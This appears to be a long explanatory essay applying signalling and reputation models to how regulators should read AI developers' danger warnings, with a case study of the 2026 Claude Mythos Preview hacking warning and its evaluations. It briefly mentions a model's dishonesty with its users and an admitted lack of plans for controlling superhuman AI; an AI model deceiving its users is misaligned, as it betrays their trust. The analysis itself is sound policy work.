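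The last column shows why an alarmist might sometimes reassure. It gives up some influence today to keep more for later. In one of Morris's examples, the biased adviser cares ten times as much about the later decision as about the present one. It lies most when its reputation is very low or very high, because a single report then barely changes its reputation.

### Why an aligned developer may withhold a warning

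Morris shows that an aligned developer may withhold a true warning so that the regulator will believe what the developer says later, even if it cares only about the regulator making good decisions.

An aligned developer whose test has just come out positive puts the chance of danger at 80%. The regulator's response equals its own estimate of that chance, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between this response and the truth, which is 1 for a dangerous model and 0 for a safe one. The regulator responds with 0.6 to a warning and 0.2 to a reassurance. Reassuring the regulator instead of warning it therefore raises today's expected loss by 0.32.

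A developer that reassures today proves it isn't an alarmist, so the regulator will take its next warning more seriously. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that the better reputation reduces the expected loss on one later decision by 0.026. If alarmists always warn, an aligned developer will tell the truth unless the later decision is more than about 12 times as important as today's.

That threshold falls if the regulator expects aligned developers to withhold some warnings. Suppose it thinks they withhold half of the warnings their tests support. A warning is then a stronger sign that the developer is an alarmist, and a reassurance is weaker evidence of safety. Withholding a warning therefore helps the developer's reputation more and harms today's decision less, so it becomes worthwhile once the later decision matters about 3 times as much as today's.

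Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, only babbling is possible in the first period. Aligned developers' efforts to look unbiased then leave the regulator with no information about either the model or the developer. This risk is greatest when today's decision is unimportant relative to the later one, which limits the damage. A developer that expects to advise on a major AI law next year might keep quiet about a moderate danger now, but it has much less reason to hide a catastrophic one.

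Tracking developers' reputations can still help the regulator, because it may restrain alarmists and show the regulator whom to trust. Morris weighs both benefits against the loss of true warnings. If the present decision matters more than the later one, aligned developers can tell the truth in equilibrium, and the regulator gains from tracking reputations.

Several changes to the model make honest warnings easier to sustain. If a developer can later prove what its test showed, the regulator can distinguish an honest mistake from an invented danger. An aligned developer that values honesty for its own sake also has a reason to warn even when nobody believes it. It can also help if alarmists and minimisers are equally common and only two reports are possible, because neither report then makes the developer look more biased than the other. But with more grades of danger, Morris expects reports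 to cluster in the middle.

A developer may also worry about looking incompetent. In an earlier draft, Morris (1997) describes a competent scientist who sees something very surprising in the laboratory. Incompetent scientists report surprises more often, so the competent one may first build a reputation by reporting conventional findings. A developer that finds an unprecedented danger has a similar reason to wait, even if nobody suspects it of seeking profit.

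### Warnings that prevent their own confirmation

So far, we have assumed that the regulator always learns whether the model was dangerous. But if the regulator acts on a warning, its precautions may prevent the accident that would have proved the warning right. Some dangers also rarely cause visible harm even without precautions. Both affect the developer's reputation in the same way.

The table continues the example in which alarmists always warn, and assumes that only a dangerous model can cause visible harm.

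| Chance that a dangerous model causes visible harm | Share of warnings followed by visible harm | Belief that the developer is aligned, after harm | The same belief, after no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 44% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% | 44% | 29% |
| 10% | 6% | 44% | 33% |
| 0% | 0% | – | 33% |

If precautions stop nine in ten accidents, the regulator sees no harm after 94% of warnings. Its belief that the developer is aligned then stays at about 33%, the level it reached after the warning. Alarmists therefore suffer little for false warnings, and aligned developers seldom get credit for true ones. An aligned developer will withhold a true warning if the later decision matters about 12 times as much as today's, or about 11 times as much if the outcome never becomes visible.

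A regulator that mistook the absence of harm for proof of a false alarm would lower its belief to 17%. This mistake would most hurt developers whose warnings led to effective precautions.

Delay weakens reputation in another way. A developer that discounts future losses at 20% a year treats a loss of 10 in five years as a loss of about 4 today. Within those five years, the executives who issued the warning may have sold their shares or left the company.

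Reassurances are easier to check than warnings, because a regulator that believes a reassurance allows the release. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an expert's reputation stays the same when nobody observes a success or failure. An evaluator that mainly wants to look competent could therefore protect itself by advising against release, since nobody would find out whether the model was safe. This encourages too many warnings, while the fear of looking biased encourages too few. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether listeners doubt the sender's competence more than its motives.

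Camara and a co-author model an expert whose advice affects how well the audience can later check it, and find that a higher initial reputation can make the expert less credible. In their model, the audience learns more about the truth when it is more convinced beforehand. With a warning, it can learn less, because a convinced regulator takes stronger precautions and then sees less of what would have happened without them.

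Independent checks can replace some of the missing evidence. *Endogenous Vindication* (2025) considers experts whose advice the public can judge only if someone carries it out. If outside reports have any chance of revealing the quality of an expert's routine work, the public eventually learns the expert's ability. But when such reports are rare, a client may wait a long time before the expert is willing to give advice. A regulator could similarly have evaluators check a random sample of warnings in a closed test environment, where a model can show a dangerous ability without hurting anyone. In the example, a conclusive check would again move the regulator's belief from 33% to 44% or 17%, whether or not the regulator had already taken precautions.

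### Punishments that also hurt the regulator

A regulator might try to keep a developer honest by threatening to permanently ignore it after one lie. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, explain why this threat may not be credible. Once the regulator has stopped listening, both sides would usually be better off if it started again, so a developer that expects them to renegotiate has little reason to fear the threat.

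Suppose a third of models are dangerous. The regulator earns 1 when it responds correctly and 0 otherwise, while the developer earns 1 whenever the regulator takes the precaution. A regulator that ignores the developer does best by never taking the precaution, which earns it 2/3 on average. If the developer were always honest and the regulator followed every report, the regulator would earn 1 each time.

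A punishment can survive renegotiation only if it doesn't leave both sides worse off. Kivinen and Kuzmics show that, among efficient arrangements, this limits the regulator's average payoff to less than 5/6, because the developer has to get something in return for its honesty. In one such arrangement, the developer always tells the truth, and the regulator rewards it by taking the precaution for slightly more than a quarter of the models it calls safe. If the developer lies, the regulator acts on only about half of its warnings for a time and takes no other precautions. The regulator earns about as much during the punishment as before, so it has no reason to end it early.

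Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that the truth comes out after every decision. If precautions hide the truth, the regulator may not know when a punishment is due.

### Imitating a more honest sender

*Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) models a patient sender that faces a new receiver in each period. Only the sender knows how much it dislikes lying, but receivers can see every earlier report and whether it was true. Senders that would lie for a large enough gain can benefit from imitating more honest ones.

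Suppose 30% of models are dangerous, regulators take a precaution if the chance of danger is at least 50%, and a developer gains from every precaution. If regulators knew that the developer would lose almost nothing by lying, the developer could get precautions for at most about 30% of models in the long run. If they thought that it might lose almost as much by lying as it gains from a precaution, it could get them for nearly 60%. The prosecutor achieved the same rate by committing to a slanted investigation, so a reputation for honesty can partly replace a binding commitment.

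At that rate, about half of the precautions are needless, and the regulator gains almost nothing from the developer's warnings. The regulator should therefore look at how often the developer's past warnings proved false, even if the developer has kept its reputation. Among developers that would still lie to get a precaution, the one with the highest lying cost gains nothing from keeping that cost private, because there is no one more honest in that group to imitate. Pei also considers ethical senders, whose lying cost exceeds anything they could gain by lying. In some equilibria, they can identify themselves with a simple statement at the start, and receivers then follow their advice.

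## One warning heard by several audiences

When a regulator hears a developer's warning, others such as investors, customers or rival developers usually hear it too, and the developer cares how each of them responds. A second audience can give the regulator reason to believe a warning it could not have trusted if told privately, or to doubt one it could have trusted.

### Opposite temptations

Suppose investors pay more for a company whose model seems dangerous, because they take danger as a sign of power, while regulators restrict such a model. The table shows what the developer gains when each audience believes its model is dangerous rather than safe.

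| The model is | Gain with investors | Gain with regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Safe | +3 | −5 | −2 |

A warning might help a developer more with investors if its model really is dangerous, because the model's abilities are real and will show in later sales. Restrictions might also hurt that developer less, because fear of lawsuits would limit the model's sales anyway.

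In separate private meetings, the developer would tell investors that either model is dangerous and regulators that either model is safe, so neither audience would learn anything. But if it makes a single public statement, it gains 2 by warning about a dangerous model and loses 2 by warning about a safe one. It therefore tells the truth, and both audiences can believe it.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, call this mutual discipline. They prove that a sender with reason to be honest with each audience in private also has reason to be honest in public, but that the reverse doesn't hold.

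The public warning is credible only because the total changes sign between the two states. If a boom in AI shares adds 3 to the gain with investors in both states, the totals become +5 and +1. The developer then warns about every model, and its statements carry no information. If regulation instead becomes harsher by 3 in both states, the developer reassures everyone, and its statements again carry no information. A rise in a company's share price after a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning carried no information, unless the gain exceeds what the company would lose to regulation if its model were safe.

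A second audience can also help or harm an honest relationship with the first. Suppose the developer gains 2 when regulators believe a true warning and loses 2 when they believe a false one, so it would be honest with them in private. If investors' belief adds 1 whether the warning is true or false, the developer gets +3 for a true warning and −1 for a false one. It stays honest in public, and investors learn something they couldn't have learned in private. If investors add 3 instead, the totals are +5 and +1. The developer now gains from a false warning too, so regulators can't trust its public warnings, though they could have trusted private ones. Farrell and Gibbons call these cases one-sided discipline and subversion, respectively. They suggest that subversion also occurs in letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less honest if the candidate will read them.

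Even when an honest public statement is possible, the developer may prefer to stay vague. Under the original numbers, regulators act once their belief that the model is dangerous reaches one third, but investors pay the higher price at only 10%. If both audiences start at 20% and the developer reveals nothing, investors treat the model as dangerous and regulators treat it as safe. The developer then gains 5 if the model is dangerous and 3 if it is safe, compared with 2 and 0 from an honest statement.

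Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss in a similar position, who has two candidates for one promotion. Both may stay with the firm if the boss reveals nothing, but an honest announcement would drive one away. If investors also needed more than 20% to pay the higher price, the developer would gain nothing by being vague, and Farrell and Gibbons would expect it to speak honestly in public.

### When the audiences want different amounts of alarm

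*How to talk to multiple audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2011) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two receivers. With quadratic losses, a sender that cares equally about both receivers speaks in public as it would to a single receiver if its bias were the average of its two biases.

Suppose a developer wants investors to respond 0.5 more strongly than is best for them, and a regulator to respond 0.5 less strongly. Both biases are too large for cheap talk to work in private, but their average is zero, so the developer can credibly announce the exact danger level in public. If it cares twice as much about investors as about the regulator, the weighted average is 0.17, and at best it can credibly announce only whether the danger level is above or below 0.17.

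| Bias with regulator | Bias with investors | Average bias | Regulator's loss, private talk | Investors' loss, private talk | Each audience's loss, public talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.061 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

In the last three rows, the developer is aligned with the regulator, which learns the exact danger level in private and does worse when investors hear the same message. The developer prefers whichever arrangement gives the lower total loss, which is public talk in the first two rows and private talk in the last two. Goltsman and Pavlov also find that a sender can often convey more by combining public and private talk, for instance by announcing a broad range in public and adding detail in private.

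Private talk loses this advantage when the listeners decide together. Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, model a chairperson who openly chooses a test, sees the result alone and then asks a committee to approve a project. A chairperson who wants approval will send each member whichever private message is most persuasive, so private messages convey nothing beyond the proposal itself. Public messages do at least as well, but in the version of the model that the paper solves fully, they can do better only when two members each share some of the chairperson's interests but conflict with each other.

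Competitors can also restrain what a company tells investors. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*, describes Gigler's 1994 model, in which a company must sell shares to raise a fixed sum before it competes with a rival. If the company claims that demand is strong, its shares sell for more, but the rival also produces more. Neither investors nor the rival could believe a claim made to them privately. When the company speaks publicly, it can credibly reveal a range for demand, but never the exact level.

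A version with only two levels of demand, 100 and 70, shows how this depends on the company's need for money. Suppose it must raise 250.

| True demand | Claimed demand | Company's profit | Share of company sold | Profit the owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,111 | 23% | 861 |
| 100 | 70 | 1,469 | 46% | 795 |
| 70 | 70 | 544 | 46% | 294 |
| 70 | 100 | 336 | 23% | 260 |

The owners do best by telling the truth whether demand is weak or strong. If they needed only 100, they would always claim weak demand to hold back the rival. If they needed 400, they would always claim strong demand to sell their shares for more. Honesty is possible only if the sum they need is between about 211 and 299. An AI developer that urgently needs capital may likewise talk up its model regardless of how rivals react, while one with plenty of cash may play its model down.

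### Testing the theory with two listeners

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's five cases on 48 Princeton students. A sender saw whether the state was heads or tails and sent a message to one receiver or, in later rounds, the same message to two. Each receiver then chose between two actions. A truth-telling rate of 50% means the messages carried no information.

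| Case | True messages in private, to first / second receiver | True messages in public: predicted | True messages in public: actual | Receivers who acted on the public message, first / second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% / 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% / 97% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% / 63% | 100% | 94% | 95% / 92% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% / 72% | 100% | 92% | 97% / 17% |
| Subversion | 97% / 72% | 50% | 80% | 22% / 69% |
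| No communication | 72% / 63% | 50% | 56% | 55% / 70% |

Under mutual discipline, senders who were unreliable with either receiver alone almost always told the truth when addressing both together. Subversion reduced honesty, but by much less than the theory predicts.

Receivers had more trouble. In the one-sided case, 92% of public messages were true, but the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's usually did the opposite of what the message implied. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers considered their own conflict with the sender but overlooked the other receiver. They made this mistake less often with experience. A regulator could make the same mistake by dismissing a public warning because the developer has an interest in avoiding or shaping regulation, without asking what the developer stood to lose with investors by lying.

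### A rival that is listening

A developer may also want to warn one audience without informing another. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping rivals. Even a warning without details can help rivals, because they may infer that only an advanced laboratory would have found such a danger.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models this problem and was prompted by Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. A laboratory knows whether its research is advanced. It may find checkable evidence that its model has a dangerous capability, and it chooses whether to publish a warning. The warning proves the danger but doesn't directly reveal whether the research is advanced. Outside defenders respond by patching the weakness, and a rival decides whether to accelerate.

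In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a danger. Advanced laboratories produce 70% of those findings, but only 10% of the evaluations that find nothing. If the danger is confirmed, the rival gains 4 by accelerating against an advanced laboratory, because the rival can still catch up. It loses 6 by accelerating against any other laboratory. It therefore accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the sender is advanced.

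Let R be the laboratory's return from warning. It includes the laboratory's own benefit from the patches and any outside reward, such as publicity or a subsidy. Preparing a warning has a cost that varies evenly between 0 and 12, for instance because some findings need more checking than others. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and any other loses 1, since an advanced one has a lead to protect. A laboratory with evidence of danger therefore warns if

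preparation cost ≤ R − (loss from acceleration × chance that the rival accelerates)

This is why advanced laboratories warn less often. Both kinds of laboratory have the same evidence and preparation costs, but advanced ones expect to lose more once they warn.

Now suppose R is 4. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn about a third of their findings. Then 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, advanced laboratories would warn about only 8% of their findings and others about 25%. Only 44% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would do better to keep to its plan.

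In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories warn about 18% of their findings, and others warn about 28%. At these rates, a warning raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is advanced from 22% to exactly 60%, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and not. A warning is therefore strong evidence of progress, though weaker than a finding published at random would be.

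Most evaluations find no danger, so silence doesn't reveal that a laboratory is advanced, as it might if everyone knew the laboratory had evidence. When a laboratory stays silent, the rival puts the chance that it is advanced at about 20% and keeps to its planned pace.

### When warnings make accidents less likely

In the example, the patches that follow a warning lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, while acceleration by the rival raises it by 4. A warning therefore reduces risk on average if the rival accelerates less than 75% of the time. The figures below are calculated from parameters Ding chose for illustration, not from data about AI companies. The last column covers all evaluations, including the 80% that find nothing.

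| Return from warning, R | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Rival accelerates after a public warning | Sender is advanced, given a public warning | Change in accident probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 11% | 60% | −0.020 |
| 2.5 | 11% | 18% | 38% | 60% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | 60% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | 61% | +0.077 |
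| 4, with a confidential channel added | 31%, a third of them confidentially | 33% | 8% | 60% | −0.159 |

A modest reward makes warnings more useful because it leads laboratories to disclose findings they would otherwise withhold. But each increase also makes the rival accelerate more often, and once the reward R exceeds 4.95, the warnings do more harm than good. An observer who checked only the warnings' accuracy and source would miss this, because the share from advanced laboratories hardly changes. When Ding lets rivals differ in how costly acceleration is, that share rises somewhat with the reward, but by less than it would if the rivals' behavior stayed the same.

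Ding proves that when laboratories get no outside reward for warning, their voluntary warnings always lower the probability of an accident. The laboratory in the example would lose 25 in an accident, so patches that cut the risk by 3 percentage points are worth 25 × 3%, or 0.75, to it. If the rival accelerates, the risk rises by 4 points, for a loss of 25 × 4%, or 1, and an advanced laboratory also loses 2 in competition. A laboratory that warns despite such losses, and pays to prepare the warning, must expect the patches to prevent more accident risk than the rival adds.

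The proof assumes that the laboratory has no other reason to warn, such as publicity, a higher share price or legal protection. It also assumes that the accident threatens everyone in the same way. If a warning protected the laboratory's own customers while the rival's haste endangered other people, the laboratory might gain from a warning that raised the overall risk. Finally, the laboratory must correctly judge how the rival will respond. Altman's charge of fear-based marketing bears on the first assumption even if every technical claim in a warning is true, because a developer that profits from publicity might warn when the harm from the rival's response outweighs the benefit of the patches.

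When returns are small (R is 1 or less), there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would take any warning as proof that the laboratory is advanced and would accelerate. Ding argues that this silence is unstable, since less advanced laboratories have more to gain by breaking it and the rival should realize this.

There is little evidence on how rivals respond to warnings. Ding notes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published test results with its warning, so rivals could learn about its progress from those. Ding cites a case in which OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI responded quickly to news of progress there, but no safety warning was involved.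 A rival may also give up if it learns that the sender's lead is too large to close, which gives advanced laboratories more reason to warn.

### Warning defenders in private

A confidential channel lets a laboratory alert defenders without alerting its rival. Suppose the channel reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so the patches lower the accident probability by only 2 points and the laboratory's return falls from 4 to 3.75. An advanced laboratory that reports confidentially gives up 0.25 but avoids the loss of 3 it would suffer if a public warning led its rival to accelerate. It prefers the confidential channel if the rival accelerates after more than 0.25/3, or about 8%, of public warnings.

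If the rival accelerated more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The rival's rate of acceleration therefore falls from 61% to 8%. Both kinds of laboratory report more of their findings, and the probability of an accident falls by more than six times as much.

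If laboratories had to publish every finding, 70% of the reports would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would always accelerate. With Ding's numbers, this would raise the accident probability by 0.2 percentage points. If laboratories instead had to report every finding through the confidential channel and nothing leaked, the probability would fall by 0.4 points. Both figures assume that laboratories would keep running the same tests.

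Ding recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential records of all evaluations, partly because readers can't tell from published warnings what laboratories withhold. Anthropic voluntarily did part of this when it shared extensive unpublished data with METR for the review of its August risk report.

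## How the models read AI developers' warnings of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview was dangerously good at hacking. The company did not put the model on general sale, but it published some of the flaws the model had found and announced a price for using it. Words, sacrifices and evidence support a warning in different ways, so a listener should judge each part of the announcement separately.

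### What Anthropic claimed, showed, withheld and sold

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected these abilities to spread soon and thought the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

The company described three examples of flaws that the model had found and developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated tests had missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, despite running the faulty line five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

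*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though the test left out some of the browser's defenses.

Anthropic withheld the model from the public, along with details of the more than 99% of flaws that developers hadn't yet fixed. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, admit that this makes some of their claims "difficult to verify". For some findings they published a hash, a short code computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash, and Anthropic can't later substitute a different file with the same hash. Once Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Carlini and colleagues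 point out that until then the file could be empty.

Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access for defensive work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

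### A rival calls it marketing

Altman compared the announcement to building a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic was actually giving away the $100 million as free usage. But it planned to charge its partners later, and free usage is a common way to win customers.

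Altman is an interested sender too. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and he said in the same interview that OpenAI would lean toward broader releases. He had reason to call the warning marketing whether or not it was true, so by his own reasoning, the accusation alone should barely change a listener's mind. Ding notes that OpenAI had run a restricted program for cybersecurity work since February and expanded it shortly after Anthropic's announcement.

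Altman may also have personal reasons to want less public fear. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* describes him asking the public to debate AI more calmly after a man, according to a criminal complaint, threw a Molotov cocktail at his house.

### Words and sacrifice

When a developer that may lean toward alarm calls the possible damage "severe", the word is cheap talk and should barely change a listener's beliefs. A dated forecast is more informative. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) predicted on May 22 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Outsiders can judge this by May 2027, and an error would hurt Anthropic's credibility.

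Withholding the model cost Anthropic the sales it would have made to the public. In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called the decision "evidence of seriousness". In June, the same blog's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". Both descriptions can be right, as the earlier delay example showed.

Anthropic also kept much of the model's value. In a report on the model's risks, Anthropic said it used Mythos Preview heavily for its own coding. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it offered access to about 150 more organizations. Within months, Anthropic publicly released a successor with added safeguards and gave trusted partners a version without some of them. So the company gave up only a few months of public sales.

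The decision should therefore raise a listener's belief in the danger somewhat. The size of the increase depends on what the publicity was worth, which outsiders don't know. They also can't tell what test result would have led Anthropic to withhold the model, because the company's safety policy didn't require withholding it.

### Evidence that outsiders could check

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported that researchers lacked the access they needed to verify Anthropic's claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute did have access. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, said the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

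The institute also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

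The evidence is weaker on how serious the discovered flaws were. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that outside contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave results for 1,752 flaws the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, judged 91% of them real but only 62% high or critical.

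The software's maintainers were even more skeptical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. The samples differ, but ratings seem to fall as raters become more independent of Anthropic.

Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl software project. Of five flaws the model reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. If 91% of reports were real bugs in every project, a result this poor would occur less than 1% of the time, so the model's accuracy probably varies a lot between projects.

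Even a listener who assumes the worst about every unchecked claim still has evidence of 1,094 serious flaws, which reviewers had confirmed by May. Anthropic could not have invented these flaws without the reviewers' help.

By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidate findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had fixed 629. The company calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure than the reviewers' verdicts, though fixes take time.

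The hashes are a weaker safeguard than they first appear. Anthropic can withdraw a hash without revealing the finding behind it, and in September Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so a listener can be sure only that a hash existed by the day it became public.

Critics also dispute that the model was special. Schneier on Security wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. Carlini and colleagues partly agree, calling publicly available models "extremely competent" at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them. Mythos Preview's lead in exploiting flaws is large. On ExploitBench, a test by academic researchers that Cheng and colleagues describe, it took full control of the targeted program for 21 of 41 known flaws.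 No other model did so even once with the same tools. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but the researchers verified the results.

These findings are strong evidence that the model could attack software better than its predecessors. They are weaker evidence that a public release would have caused serious damage, because that also depends on how well defenders respond. They provide almost no evidence about human extinction.

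Suppose a listener initially sees a 20% chance that a public release would have caused serious damage, and thinks the evidence is 4 times as likely if that is true as if it is false. The probability then rises to 50%, even if the listener gives no weight to Anthropic's words or its sacrifice. If the decision to withhold the model has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability rises to 60%. But this last step counts the same evidence twice if Anthropic was only reacting to results the listener has already seen.

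### The skeptics' argument

Altman's charge is one version of a wider argument:

1. A dangerous AI model must be a capable one.
2. Capability attracts customers and investors.
3. A developer therefore gains from a warning, whether or not it is true.
4. Developers' warnings therefore carry no information.

Serazio argues that warnings of danger help sell AI, because a system that could wipe out civilization should also be able to handle some work emails. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026), Marx adds that such predictions distract regulators from harm that AI is already doing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work demands unprecedented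 investment.

A model that is dangerous because it can hack is also a capable model, but some hazards, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty with its users, only make a product look bad. Marx's main example of present harm is ChatGPT's reported help to someone planning a school shooting, which no company would advertise.

The fact that a developer gains from its warnings also doesn't mean that they carry no information. The table uses invented numbers to show a developer's net gain from a warning that listeners believe.

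| Assumption | Net gain if the model is dangerous | Net gain if it is safe | When the developer warns | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning brings 5 in either case and costs nothing | +5 | +5 | Always | 1 |
| It brings 5 if the model is dangerous and 2 if it is safe | +5 | +2 | Always | 1 |
| It brings 5, but the resulting restrictions cost 2 if the model is dangerous and 6 if it is safe | +3 | −1 | Only if dangerous | No upper limit |
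| It brings 5, but the developer must withhold the model, which costs 3 if it is dangerous and 9 if it is safe | +2 | −4 | Only if dangerous | No upper limit |

The skeptics' conclusion follows if a warning brings the developer the same gain whether its model is dangerous or safe, costs nothing and comes with no evidence. The two gains can differ, as long as the developer still benefits from warning when its model is safe.

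The skeptics' argument fails when a developer provides evidence, even if the developer gains equally from warning whether or not its model is dangerous. A developer may want to publish a working attack on OpenBSD whatever the truth about its model, but it can do so only if it has one. The skeptics' conclusion also has to hold for every developer, since warnings from a group that includes some honest developers still carry some information.

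Serazio writes that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and so doesn't take the last step. Marx goes beyond that step and says that the futuristic scenarios will never happen. The skeptics' premises concern developers' motives, so they can't support that claim. At most, they leave the listener's prior belief unchanged.

### Alexander's reply

In October, Alexander answered the skeptics with three claims: experts outside the companies are just as concerned, the companies' leaders were concerned before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

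Only the claim about outside experts bears directly on the danger. Alexander cites Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher. Of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have warned of catastrophe. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company valued at $3 billion. His example counts against any theory that a stake in AI always makes people exaggerate its danger.

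The survey is evidence from researchers who gain little from AI companies' sales, but their 1,580 responses aren't independent of one another. The researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they may share the same mistakes. Most have also never tested the companies' unreleased models, so their answers can't confirm a warning about a particular unreleased model.

The claim that the leaders held these views early concerns their motive. Besides the 2013 discussion, Alexander quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, hoped that AI developers could learn to cooperate on safety. Amodei also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of developers to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. This history makes it unlikely that the warnings are a recently invented sales pitch, though sincerity alone doesn't make a warning about a particular model informative.

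Warnings from people who were willing to give up money to speak are stronger evidence of sincerity. Alexander mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal makes a sales motive implausible, but it doesn't show that his estimate of the danger is right.

The claim that a plot would hurt the companies is also about motive, but it bears on whether the danger is real too. If false alarms bring regulation and lawsuits that outweigh the extra sales, a developer has a reason to warn only when it believes the danger is real. Showing this would require estimating the gains and losses, since a warning could hurt the industry and still help one company raise money. The S-1 filing is a better test than a blog post because investors can sue over its contents.

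### When an insider gives a probability

In September, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there working to make AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications mistake or calculated fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic's expected stock listing.

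Coxon had written that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A marketer would say that too, so the denial carries no information. Coxon's resignation is more informative, because it probably meant giving up millions of dollars in shares. Hubinger kept his job, but he also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than humans. That admission is more credible than the percentage, because a salesman would have little reason to volunteer it.

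Hubinger's figure is close to what more than half of the surveyed researchers had already said, though they weren't asked about the same decade, so it adds little to what a well-informed listener already knew. Surviving the decade would also be only weak evidence against it. If one forecaster puts the risk at 10% and another at 1%, ten years of survival are 90% likely on the first view and 99% likely on the second. After those ten years, a listener who first thought the two equally credible would still give the gloomier one a 48% chance of being right.

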